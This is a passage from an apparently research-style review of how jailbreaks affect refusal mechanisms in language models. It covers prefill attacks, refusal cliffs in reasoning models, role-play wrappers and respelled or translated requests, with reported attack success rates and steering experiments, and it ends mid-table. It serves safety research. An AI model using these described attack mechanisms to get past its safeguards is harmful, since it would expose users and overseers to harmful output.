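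These results are compatible with those of Huang and colleagues, because one head can keep its normal output while the combined output of eight heads falls. They also show that pooling attacks can hide differences between attacks. *Robust Harmful Features* included GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN in its sample, but the two heads respond quite differently to AutoDAN than to GCG and PAIR.

The PAIR result has a simpler possible explanation. He et al. found that some jailbroken answers begin with a refusal and then provide the harmful content anyway. In their example of a PAIR prompt, refusal words stayed likely up to the final layer. A strong refusal signal before the answer would then correctly predict the opening refusal, and the model would produce the harmful content later. This might also explain some of the active refusal signal that *HARC* found under PAIR, although that study used a different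 Llama model.

### Is "routing around" the right name?

The residual stream adds up contributions from many components, so an attack can suppress early heads and still leave the refusal direction active in the middle layers. Suppose early heads supply 3 units of refusal, other components supply 5, and the model refuses when the total exceeds 6. An attack that removes the early heads' contribution leaves 5 units, more than 60% of the signal, but the model complies because the total is now below 6. That would be partial suppression. It is a realistic possibility because Chang and colleagues found a gradual effect when they shifted the refusal projection.

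The early heads might instead affect something that turns the refusal signal into a refusal. Frank describes such a mechanism in Qwen3-8B, where a signal for politically sensitive content forms at layers 15 and 16, and a head at layer 17 then helps trigger later heads that strengthen the push towards refusal. Disabling the layer 17 head reduced the contributions of five of the six later heads tested, although it contributes less than 1% of the final push directly. An attack that disabled such a head could produce compliance while leaving the earlier signal intact, which would clearly be routing around the signal.

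The order is different in *Robust Harmful Features*, where most of the suppressed heads come before the active ones. Frank's arrangement could still apply if later layers read the early heads' output directly from the residual stream, but nobody has shown that they do. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) found that success in Llama-2-7B was associated with changed paths of computation, not suppressed features, but only four of their 30 attacks succeeded.

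The researchers suppressed the compromised heads but report only how often the model complied. Because they knew what caused it to comply in this experiment, they could have distinguished the two possibilities by also measuring the projection onto the refusal direction in the middle layers. If the projection stayed high, the model would have routed around the refusal direction, and if it fell, suppressing the heads would have suppressed the direction from upstream.

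"Partial suppression" describes the measured drops in the two smaller models better than "routing around" does. Llama-3-70B is a stronger candidate for routing around because its drop was only 11%, but that figure comes from 40 successful attacks and has the same problem with absolute values. These experiments support little beyond the claim in the abstract on the conference website that attacks "may not fully eliminate" the internal safety signals.

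## Answers forced to begin with agreement

The jailbreaks covered so far change the prompt, so they can lower the refusal signal before the answer begins. In a prefill attack, the attacker leaves the prompt unchanged but writes the first few words of the model's answer, usually a phrase of agreement, and the model continues from there. Anyone who runs an open model can do this. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 open models and found that all of them were vulnerable and that larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones.

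The forced words come after the whole prompt, including the post-instruction tokens. Since a token's vector can't depend on later tokens, every activation over the prompt is identical with and without the attack, so the attack can't have suppressed the refusal direction there. The model's prediction for the first word of its answer is also unchanged and is still a refusal, but the attacker replaces it with the forced words.

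When an answer is forced to begin with agreement, the model predicts its next word from the vector at the last forced token rather than the one at the end of the prompt. That vector carries a refusal signal only if attention heads bring one forward from the prompt or later layers compute a new one.

### Refusal collapses while the prompt reading stays the same

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, a July 2026 study by the independent researcher Alex Kwon, examines this attack in the most detail. Kwon trained a harm probe, a classifier that scores the activation at the last prompt token from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). In Qwen2.5-1.5B, starting the answer with a short agreeing phrase cut refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The harmful requests that the model then answered averaged 0.975 on the probe, compared with 0.966 for refused requests and 0.055 for harmless ones.

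The close match between 0.975 and 0.966 is expected, because the two groups contain nearly the same requests, read from identical activations. Almost no requests were still refused under the attack, so the "refused" group consists of requests the model refused without it. The high scores still rule out a failure to recognize harm, because the model represents these requests as harmful and answers them anyway.

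The same thing happened in other models:

| Model | Refusal without the attack | Refusal under the attack | Harm score of answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.975 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% | 0.981 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 100% | 0% | 0.907 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98% | 24% | Not given |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 100% | 15% | 0.96 |

The probe also separated harmful from harmless requests perfectly in the 7B model. Kwon counted refusals by matching phrases, which could count an evasive or garbled answer as compliance. However, a closer check of 48 answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B that were not counted as refusals found that 45 were harmful.

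A less committal opening produced a more even split, with 41 refusals and 29 answers. Among these 70 requests, those with higher harm scores were somewhat more likely to be refused (AUC 0.63 to 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction). So the harm signal still seems to influence the outcome when the opening is weak, although the sample is small.

The probe may measure refusal rather than harm, because it uses activations from the end of the template, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by whether the model refuses, not by harm. However, when Kwon tested harmless questions worded to sound dangerous, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 59% of them, but their average harm score was only 0.225, so the probe follows harm more closely than refusal. The probe is also a trained classifier, not a difference of means, so its scores can't be read as projections onto the refusal direction.

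### Adding signals back to the answer

Because the prompt is unchanged, any restoration has to happen in the answer. Kwon ran these tests mainly on Qwen2.5-1.5B and repeated several on Phi-3-mini. The restoration test mentioned earlier added the probe's harm direction across the answer at layer 12. Refusal returned on 48% of attacked requests, compared with an average of 14% for random directions, a difference of 34 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22 to 46). When Kwon computed the direction from a separate set of requests, the figures were 42% and 13%.

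The random directions varied widely around their average, and some restored refusal on as many as 60% of requests. The harm direction therefore has a real effect, but part of that effect comes simply from disturbing the model.

Kwon next added the refusal direction to different parts of the answer, keeping the strength at each token the same. Adding it to the first half restored refusal on 42% of requests, about as many as adding it to the whole answer (41%). Adding it to the second half restored refusal on only 6%, even at double strength.

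"First half" here means the forced words plus roughly the first seven generated tokens. Adding the direction only to generated tokens restored at most 3%, and adding it to the forced words plus one generated token restored about 10%. The signal apparently has to be present on the forced words and on several tokens after them.

In another test, Kwon replaced the whole activation at the start of the answer with the average activation from harmful prompts, which restored refusal on essentially every request. The test failed its control, because the average from harmless prompts had the same effect. Inserting either average had broken the continuation, and the model fell back on refusing.

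Transplanting a refusing state worked much better than adding the harm direction. Kwon averaged the activations early in the answer when the model was refusing normally and when it was complying under the attack, then added the difference to attacked runs on 100 new requests:

x′ = x + (mean while refusing − mean while complying)

Kwon restored refusal on 74% of requests by adding this difference to the first half of the answer, while a random vector of the same length restored none. Adding the difference raised refusals of harmless requests only from 12% to 18%. In Phi-3-mini, it restored refusal on 69% of requests, and the random vector did so on 2%.

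The size of this addition is easier to justify than in most restoration tests because it equals the average gap between the two runs. However, in the refusing runs the model was already writing a refusal, so the vector includes whatever represents an apology in progress, and adding it may make the model continue as if it were already apologizing. The transplant shows that the model's state early in the answer controls what follows, but not that the attack removed a refusal signal from that state.

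### The same effect without safety training

If the forced words interfere with the safety mechanism, their effect should depend on safety training. Kwon tested this by cutting the attention from early answer tokens to the forced words. As a control, Kwon cut the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt. The comparison included base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no safety training.

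| Model | Harmful content under the attack | Attention to forced words cut | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B chat | 51% | 18% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B base | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B chat | 16% | 0% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 68% | 30% | 66% |

Cutting this attention reduced harmful content by similar amounts in the 1.5B chat and base models. A base model hasn't been trained to refuse, so the forced words must sustain its harmful answer through ordinary text continuation. The simplest explanation is that they do the same in the chat model.

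Safety training affects what replaces the harmful answer. In the 1.5B chat model, refusal rose from 3% to 24% after the cut, compared with 1% for the control. About 24% of the probability that the cut took from compliant words went to refusal words in the chat model, compared with 3% in the base model. But refusal did not rise in the 7B chat model, where it was 24% before the cut and 20% after.

The base-model comparison is the most informative part of the study. It identifies what keeps a harmful answer going, but not what happens to the refusal signal. The comparison would look the same whether a chat model had no refusal signal at the answer tokens or had one that the continuation outweighed. The evidence also comes from one independent author and mostly from small models, so it needs replication in larger models.

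### Why refusal depends on the opening words

The importance of text continuation fits an earlier finding about safety training. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared chat models with their base versions on the same harmful answers. At each token, they measured the difference between the two models' next-token predictions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. In both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the difference was much larger at the first few tokens than later, a pattern they called *shallow safety alignment*.

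Researchers also forced base models to begin their answers with a refusal. Llama 2's base model normally gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, but to only 2.1% when its answer began "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma's base model, the figure fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model can thus complete a refusal without safety training, so safety training only needs to start the refusal.

The probability of a harmful answer shows why this shortcut is enough during training:

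P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(the rest, given that opening)

Training can make harmful answers very unlikely by making harmful openings very unlikely, even if the model would almost always continue from such an opening. A prefill attack supplies the opening, so the outcome depends only on whether the model continues. Ordinary training rarely tests this, because people don't write example answers that start harmfully and then refuse, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal seldom produces a harmful opening that training could penalise. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were forced, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time. With 40 forced tokens, the rate was 57.0%.

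Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a mathematical account of why training stays shallow. Training raises the probability p of each correct next token by adjusting the raw score that the model gives it. The slope of the loss with respect to that score is

slope = p − 1

so a token that the model already predicts with near certainty contributes almost nothing. Once a refusal has begun, the base model finds the rest of it fairly predictable, and most of the learning falls on the opening. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also traces shallow alignment to weaker training signals at later tokens.

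The theory assumes that p gets close to 1, but Lyu and colleagues measured average probabilities of only around 0.5 for later tokens. At 0.5 the slope is still half its maximum. Predictability can therefore explain why the model learns less from later tokens, but probably not why it learns so little from them.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples that begin with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, which reduced attack success with 40 forced tokens from 57.0% to 4.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that changing the order of training examples also suppresses unsafe words later in the answer and improves resistance to prefilling.

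In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) forced much longer harmful openings and found that deeper training mostly moves the point of failure further into the answer. With 500 forced tokens, a Gemma 2 9B model trained with Qi and colleagues' method refused only 58.1% of AdvBench requests, compared with 0.4% for the original model. The training method in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), which targets jailbreak prompts, cut the average success rate of prefill attacks across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%, but the rate for Llama3-8B stayed above 83%.

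### Does the refusal signal fail to form, or does something outweigh it?

In a prefill attack, the refusal signal is more informative when measured at the answer tokens, where the evidence suggests that it often fails to form. At the post-instruction tokens, the signal is exactly what it would be on a refused request, so an attack measured there counts as routing around by definition. But that measurement only reflects a prediction that the attacker has discarded.

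Zhang and colleagues found that models still have the information they need to refuse partway through a harmful answer. They inserted the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn into the middle of the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 forced tokens, but more than 95% of the time with this insertion, even after 500. In open models, a simple classifier reading the inserted tokens told harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy, but was much less accurate when reading the latest token of the answer. By then the model can read the harmful text in its answer as well as the request, which may also be why harm signals return during other jailbroken answers. Still, models don't seem to use this information to refuse at ordinary answer tokens as they do at the inserted ones.

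*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) tracks a refusal score and a harmfulness score through the answers of Llama-3.1-8B. The refusal score measures how strongly an activation points towards words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and the harmfulness score does the same for words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". Neither score uses the standard refusal or harmfulness direction. The table gives average scores at layer 19 for 383 successful and 189 failed attacks, in standard deviations above the average for harmless answers.

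| Signal and outcome | Start of forced opening | End of forced opening | While answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, attack succeeded | 1.57 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Refusal, attack failed | 2.16 | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| Harmfulness, attack succeeded | 1.55 | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| Harmfulness, attack failed | 1.56 | 1.57 | 1.80 |

In successful attacks, the refusal score fell almost to the harmless level, while the harmfulness score stayed well above it. The forced words themselves may cause part of this fall. Kwon found that the reading along the harm direction at the start of the answer dropped from 2.80 to 0.22 under the attack, and to −0.82 when the forced opening was an innocuous remark.

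The opening's wording can't explain the gap between successful and failed attacks, however, because Yang and colleagues used the same opening for every request. Refusal scores already differed by 0.59 at the start of this opening and by 0.94 at its end, before the model had written anything. Scores from while the model is answering are weaker evidence, since a model writing a refusal will naturally point towards refusal words.

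Yang and colleagues also restored a difference-of-means direction taken from the template, topping it up throughout the forced opening and the answer. Attack success on one set of requests fell from 65.2% to 1.3% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 77.3% to 1.0% in Qwen3.5-4B. When they used random directions instead, it was 49.5% and 45.4%. In Gemma 4 E4B, random directions also stopped nearly every attack, so the restoration result there is weak evidence about refusal. They chose the strength by trying values up to 24 times the model's level along the direction before the attack, so the successes don't show that replacing only the missing amount would be enough.

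In at least one model, a missing refusal signal also can't fully explain why prefill attacks work. When Yang and colleagues added a fixed refusal direction at a single layer of Gemma 4 E4B, refusals of safe questions that sound dangerous rose from 12% to 80%. Prefill attacks still succeeded 85.6% of the time, compared with 82.7% without the addition, so a signal strong enough to make the model refuse harmless questions did not stop harmful answers that had already begun. In Qwen3-8B, the same kind of addition cut attack success from 67.7% to 5.8%, so how easily a forced opening outweighs refusal seems to depend on the model.

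## Reasoning models and the refusal signal before the answer

Prefill attacks showed that a few forced words can lead a chat model into a harmful answer even though the refusal signal at the end of the prompt is unchanged. A reasoning model writes a chain of reasoning, often thousands of tokens long, before it answers, and any of those tokens might raise or lower the refusal signal.

In an ordinary chat model, the answer starts right after the prompt, so one measurement covers both the end of the prompt and the start of the answer. In a reasoning model, the reasoning comes between them, and the signal could be high after the prompt but low by the time the answer starts. A researcher would then conclude that the model had routed around the refusal direction if they measured only after the prompt, or that something had suppressed it if they measured only before the answer. A signal that is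 present during the reasoning but gone when the answer begins has been suppressed late.

Most of the evidence comes from plain harmful requests to models with weak safety training, not from jailbreaks. It shows where a reasoning model can lose its refusal signal, but jailbreaks may not work the same way.

### How much the reasoning determines

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether the prompt alone determines if a reasoning model complies. They gave four open models 1,946 prompts, some clearly harmful and some borderline. They sampled five chains of reasoning per prompt and five answers per chain, and scored each answer for compliance from 0 to 1. In all four models, scores varied much less among answers that shared a chain than among answers that shared only a prompt. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a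 chain was 0.003.

The model's activations over a prompt are identical for all 25 answers to it. When the model refuses in some answers and complies in others, measurements at the end of the prompt therefore cannot be used to predict which it will do in a given answer.

The researchers then picked the 32 prompts per model where the reasoning mattered most, cut the chains of thought after each sentence and had the model rewrite the rest. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined whether the model complied. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. The outcome emerged more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B, which was explicitly trained to reason about safety rules. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) also reports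 that models often encode the safety decision early, so much of the later reasoning may only rationalise it.

### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, followed the refusal signal through the whole chain. They used a logistic regression probe, not a difference of means, which turns a last-layer activation h into a score between 0 and 1:

refusal score = σ(w · h + b)

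Here w and b are learned, and σ is the function that maps any number into that range. The training activations came from the last of the template tokens that close the reasoning, just before the answer. Half came from harmful requests that the model refused and half from harmless ones that it answered. The probe classified over 95% of held-out examples correctly. The researchers then applied it to every token of the prompt and the reasoning.

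In poorly aligned models, the score rose gradually and plateaued at about the level seen in related, well-aligned models. It then dropped sharply at the closing tokens, a drop Yin and colleagues call the *refusal cliff*. Models that did better on safety tests, such as the thinking version of Qwen3, showed little or no drop, and some of their scores rose at the end.

The low score at the bottom of the cliff is only weak evidence of late suppression, although the pattern resembles it. The probe reads the last layer at the token from which the model predicts the first word of its answer, and it was trained to recognise a coming refusal at that point, so a low score there shows little more than that the model is about to comply.

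The high score during the reasoning is the surprising result, but it is also less reliable. The probe's training data included no examples from the middle of a reasoning chain and never separated harm from refusal. A high score halfway through may therefore mean only that the model represents the topic as harmful. In that case, the model would never have formed a strong refusal signal, and the closing tokens would have had little to suppress.

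#### The heads that lower the score

To find what causes the drop, Yin and colleagues took each attention head's output at the cliff and scored it with the probe on its own:

head score = w · (head output) + b

A small number of attention heads, mostly in deeper layers, pushed strongly against refusal. Before any heads were switched off, the two distilled DeepSeek models in the study gave harmful answers to about 32% of the plain requests in JailbreakBench. Switching off 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. Switching off 10% of the heads more than doubled the refusal score, but the researchers did not generate answers at that level because removing so many heads can make the text collapse.

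Earlier experiments on chat models removed heads that write towards refusal, whereas the heads removed here write against it. Removing them is therefore a kind of restoration test that doesn't require choosing how much of the refusal direction to add. The return of refusal supports late suppression at the closing tokens. It is also evidence against routing around the refusal direction, because the signal still leads to refusal once the opposing heads are gone.

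Because the probe uses the last layer, there is another possible explanation. A head that favours an agreeable first word would score low on this probe. Removing several such heads could produce a refusal without showing what had happened to the refusal signal in earlier layers. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that removing heads can damage other abilities and that the remaining components may partly compensate.

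The reasoning contributes to the drop in the refusal signal. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and inserted the tokens that close it, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often. These closing tokens are nearly the same in every chain, so whatever lowers the signal there must come from the earlier text.

### An earlier drop, at the first word of the reasoning

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found a drop at the other end of the chain. They compared distilled DeepSeek models with ordinary chat models from the same families. They first switched off 200 safety-related heads in each chat model and used the resulting changes to derive a refusal vector v for every layer. They then averaged the projection over all L layers at each token t:

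S(t) = (1/L) Σ (h · v)

Over the prompt, the reasoning models' refusal signal partly matched that of their chat counterparts. At the first generated token, the reasoning models' signal fell while the chat models' signal stayed high. Relative to the average size of the readings, the gap between the reasoning and chat models widened by 189% for the Llama pair, 100% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen pair and 20% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen pair.

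A drop in the refusal signal as the reasoning starts is compatible with the cliff before the answer. The signal could recover as the model discusses the request, then fall again. Yin and colleagues rescaled reasoning chains of different lengths to a common range, so a dip lasting a token or two would hardly show in their results.

It is less clear whether the early drop explains compliance. Reasoning models nearly always begin with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when they go on to refuse. *First Token Matters* traced the likely next words through the layers and found that refusal words became less likely in the late layers whether the model eventually refused or complied. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model also showed a noticeable drop on harmless requests. Part of the drop therefore probably reflects how these models start to reason.

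The researchers also ran a restoration test, adding the refusal vector at only the first generated token. A small network set the amount by estimating, from the reasoning model's activations, how far that model's projection fell below its chat counterpart's. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, this cut harmful answers from 49.2% to 15.0% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 37.4% to 7.4% in the 8-billion-parameter one. The amount added is better justified than in most restoration tests, although it is based on a comparison with another model rather than on a measured loss in the reasoning model.

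However, forcing the reasoning to begin with the single word "Safety" did about as well, with rates of 20.1% and 4.5%. The comparison also lacks a control that uses a random direction of equal size. Because a first sentence can change so much in these models, the test may mostly show that intervening at the start of the reasoning is effective. The conclusion that the refusal signal is suppressed at the first reasoning token is therefore tentative, and it applies only to plain requests.

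Jailbreaks seem to involve more than this drop. A learned token placed at the start of the reasoning cut harmful answers to StrongREJECT from 37.3% to 2.2% in the 8-billion-parameter model, but GCG attacks still succeeded 25.3% of the time, down from 62.0%. *First Token Matters* suggests that such attacks interfere with the model's recognition of harm. The suffix experiments suggest instead that the suffix diverts attention at the template tokens, before any reasoning begins.

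### When the written reasoning carries the refusal

A low refusal signal can also affect what the model writes, and that text can still influence the answer after the signal recovers. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the effect of the signal from the effect of the text in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. On 100 harmful requests that the model refuses, they steered it away from refusal by subtracting a refusal direction computed at the end of the prompt. The table gives the highest compliance they obtained at any layer.

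| Steered away from refusal while answering | Reasoning | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| No | Rewritten under steering | 48% |

With the original reasoning kept, steering worked on fewer than half of the requests. A direction computed at the end of the reasoning instead of the prompt did only slightly better, at 43%. The original reasoning seems to sustain the refusal, since removing it raised compliance to 70%. In the last row, the researchers stopped steering but kept the reasoning that steering had produced, and the model still complied with about half of the requests.

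*Beyond a Single Direction* concludes that the reasoning partly rebuilds the refusal signal. That is plausible, but the experiment measured the model's answers, not the projection onto the refusal direction, so the reasoning text might lead to refusal without using that direction. The automatic judge agreed with human labels on only 86% of a 50-answer sample, and the result comes from one model.

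This seems to conflict with the finding that cutting the reasoning short makes models refuse more, probably because the requests differed. *Beyond a Single Direction* used only requests that the model refuses, so the original reasoning favoured refusal. The cliff appears when a model reasons its way to a harmful answer, and in those cases less reasoning leads to more refusal.

These results make both standard interventions, ablation and restoration, harder to interpret. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that directional ablation increased harmful compliance in all four of their models, but less reliably than in chat models, and scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30%. If an attack lowers the refusal signal early and the model then writes compliant reasoning, restoring the signal just before the answer may not be enough to produce a refusal, even though its loss led to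 the compliance.

### Role-play when the model reasons first

As part of their role-play study, Chowdhury and colleagues tested a jailbreak directly on a reasoning model. They ran their four role-play wrappers on Qwen3-14B with reasoning switched on and with it switched off.

| Benchmark | Harmful compliance, reasoning off | Harmful compliance, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 97.4% | 91.1% |
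| HarmBench | 87.5% | 87.9% |

Reasoning offered little protection against the wrappers. With reasoning on but no wrapper, harmful compliance was 0.4% on AdvBench and 29.5% on HarmBench, and the wrappers raised it substantially.

Harmfulness retention, the share of the harmful–harmless difference that remains at the request, was 0.751 on AdvBench and 0.864 on HarmBench with reasoning on. The values were almost the same with reasoning off, as expected, because Qwen3's template sets the mode after the request. The harmful–harmless difference at the template tokens was much weaker in both modes.

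The template reading comes before the reasoning, so role-play had already shrunk the difference before the model wrote anything. If this is suppression, it is already present at the end of the prompt. But the difference could also shrink because harmless prompts score higher. The measurement also doesn't show whether the refusal signal stays low throughout the reasoning or recovers and then drops again at the closing tokens.

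Models' written reasoning suggests that they often still recognize harm under role-play. *Knowing-but-doing* (Haiming Qin and colleagues, 2026), cited by Chowdhury and colleagues, found that models can comply with harmful role-play requests even when their written reasoning acknowledges the safety risk. Failure to recognize the harm is a poor explanation for those cases. But the written reasoning alone can't show whether the jailbreak suppressed the refusal direction or routed around it, because a model could acknowledge the risk with a strong refusal signal or a weak one. The case would count as routing around if the signal were still strong at the closing tokens, and as late suppression if it had been strong at the sentence about risk but was weak by the end.

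### Long harmless reasoning

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) studies an attack that surrounds a harmful request with long harmless reasoning. It reports that a refusal direction still influences refusal in reasoning models, but that the harmless reasoning dilutes the refusal-related activation while attention moves away from the harmful tokens.

Adversarial suffixes also divert attention, but their length alone doesn't explain it. Length is part of how this attack works because thousands of harmless tokens can together leave the request with a small share of a head's attention, even if each attracts little. The refusal signal is weaker when measured after the long reasoning, which favours suppression over routing around. Measuring it at the request itself could still show that the model recognises the harm. The weaker signal alone doesn't establish that dilution causes the compliance,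 because a long run of harmless reasoning could also make a cooperative answer the natural continuation, as a forced opening does.

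## Harmful requests the model fails to recognise

When a model fails to recognise a request as harmful, activation along the refusal direction stays low even though the refusal mechanism works. CodeAttack seems to exploit this failure in Llama. The same failure may also explain why models comply with some harmful requests after an attacker translates them, respells them in another script or moves the harmful part into an image.

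### Why non-recognition looks like suppression

An attacked request may have a low projection onto the refusal direction at the end of the prompt because the model never computed a harm signal, or because the attack stopped the model from passing that signal on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harmless requests score 3 and refused harmful ones score 8. An attacked request could score 3 for either reason, and raising its score to 8 could produce a refusal in both cases.

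To find out whether a model recognised a disguised request as harmful, a researcher has to measure harm earlier, at the last token of the request, and compare harmful requests with harmless ones in the same disguise. If the harmful requests still stand out there, the model recognised the harm and lost the signal later. If they don't, it probably never recognised it. A simpler check is to read the model's answers. A model that understood a dangerous request but failed to refuse it should give a dangerous answer, whereas one that didn't understand it will probably write about something else.

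### Translated requests and the trouble with harm probes

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models in 23 languages. Refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages, which have plenty of online text, to 43.9% in low-resource languages such as Swahili and Amharic. A direction computed from ten high-resource languages separated harmful from harmless requests in most of the other languages, with an AUC above 0.85. Harmful requests scored lower along this direction in the low-resource languages, and adding the direction restored many refusals. Aziz and colleagues conclude that the models usually represent the harm but don't act on it.

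I think this conclusion is too strong. The direction comes from the final token, where refusal forms, and removing it from Qwen2.5-7B ended nearly all refusals, so it resembles the refusal direction more than the harmfulness direction. A lower reading could therefore come from suppressed refusal or from weaker recognition of harm.

The harmless requests were also clearly harmless, so the two groups could have been separated partly by subject and wording. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested this by replacing everyday harmless requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. They trained a harm probe on English and applied it to nine other languages. In Qwen2.5-7B, the replacement lowered the probe's AUC from 0.977 to 0.561, close to chance, on Amharic, but only from 1.000 to 0.993 on French. A high AUC against clearly harmless requests is therefore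 poor evidence that the model recognised the harm.

A low score doesn't prove that the model fails to recognise harm, because a probe trained only on English may miss a harm signal that takes a different form in Amharic. Machine translation may also have blurred the difference between dangerous requests and those that only sound dangerous. But translation quality can't easily explain all of the results, since Telugu and Vietnamese had similar translation scores, yet the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and by 0.019 in Vietnamese.

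Two other studies suggest that weak recognition is at least part of the problem. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that removing the English refusal direction ends refusal in other languages too, so the models use one mechanism across languages. But harmful and harmless requests were less clearly separated outside English, and the harmful requests that models answered lay between the two groups. In *Minionese* (2026), Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra sorted failures in 18 languages by whether the harm signal, the refusal signal or both were too weak. Both were weak in most cases, and no failure combined a strong harm signal with a suppressed refusal signal. Recognition may therefore be a matter of degree, with a harm signal that is present but too weak to trigger a refusal.

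### Requests respelled in another script

*Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) tested comprehension separately from refusal in ten open Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. It used 200 harmful requests from AdvBench in six written forms. These included Arabizi, which is Arabic in Latin letters and numerals, as many people type it online; ITRANS, a fixed scheme for writing Hindi in Latin characters; and Leetspeak, which replaces some English letters with digits.

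The table shows how the average outcome across the ten models changed when a request was respelled. The few remaining answers were unusable text.

| Change of script | Refusal | Off-topic answer | On-topic answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic to Arabizi | 93.2% to 25.4% | 1.2% to 64.2% | 5.6% to 5.0% |
| Hindi to ITRANS | 92.5% to 31.8% | 1.4% to 57.5% | 5.8% to 8.7% |
| English to Leetspeak | 98.0% to 47.8% | 0.1% to 51.8% | 2.0% to 0.4% |

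Respelling removed most refusals of the Arabic and Hindi requests, but the models mostly wrote about something else instead of complying. Only 1.0% of all 12,000 answers contained specific, usable harmful content, and no model exceeded 4.5% on any respelled form. These low rates are the study's best evidence that the models did not recognise the requests, because a model that had lost only its refusal signal should have given many more harmful answers.

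An attack's reported success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. Ifebi and colleagues counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, and reported a 99% success rate for romanised Korean in Llama-3.1-8B. In many of those answers, the model may have misunderstood the request. Ifebi and colleagues attribute the result to a collapse of the harm representation, but they measured that representation on ordinary translations rather than romanised text.

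#### The models can work out the meaning when asked

Bin Safi found that the models can often read the respelled text, so an inability to read it doesn't fully explain their failure to recognise harmful requests. The study gave each model a respelled request and four possible meanings with similar wording, then read the model's choice from the probabilities of the four answer letters. The model wrote no answer, so it could not refuse. Qwen3-4B chose correctly in 78.5% of the Arabizi trials, compared with 25% for guessing. In ordinary use, it refused or answered only 4% of the same requests.

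In all 12 combinations of model and script where the models could handle the question format, they identified a request's meaning more often than they responded to it, by 22 to 80.5 percentage points. The gap was still 15 to 53.5 points when the answer options were in English, so that a model could not match an Arabizi request to its Arabic original by sound.

A model that can understand a request may not do so when it answers. The multiple-choice question prompts the model to look for a meaning, which may produce a representation that never forms in ordinary use. A model can therefore score well on the question and still fail to recognise a harmful request when answering it.

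#### Decoding the request first

If the missing step is reading, making the model read first should bring refusal back. Bin Safi asked five models to convert each request to its usual script and then gave them their own version to answer. The share of lost refusals that this recovered is

gap closed = (refusal after decoding − refusal when respelled) / (refusal in the usual script − refusal when respelled)

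Refusal rose in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and script. The table shows the best result and some less successful ones, each based on 50 requests.

| Model and script | Refusal when respelled | After decoding | In the usual script | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, ITRANS | 34% | 86% | 100% | 79% |
| Qwen3-8B, Leetspeak | 16% | 50% | 100% | 40% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Arabizi | 48% | 54% | 98% | 12% |
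| Qwen3-4B, Arabizi | 6% | 0% | 94% | −7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Leetspeak | 74% | 42% | 98% | −133% |

Decoding helped least with Arabizi, which has no standard spelling. The models sometimes converted a dangerous word into a harmless phrase and then answered the harmless version. Across all 15 combinations, more accurate decoding correlated with a larger recovery (0.62, or about 0.58 without the extreme Llama result).

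These results show that the refusal mechanism still works, but they don't by themselves rule out suppression. If the unusual spelling had suppressed the refusal signal, decoding the request into ordinary script could also have restored refusal. The off-topic answers make suppression less likely.

#### Removing the refusal direction from requests the model did read

The model still refused some respelled requests. To test whether these refusals use the ordinary mechanism, Bin Safi computed a refusal direction from requests in the usual script and removed it while the model responded to respelled ones.

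| Model and script | Refused requests tested | Refusals lost, usual-script direction removed | Refusals lost, random direction removed |
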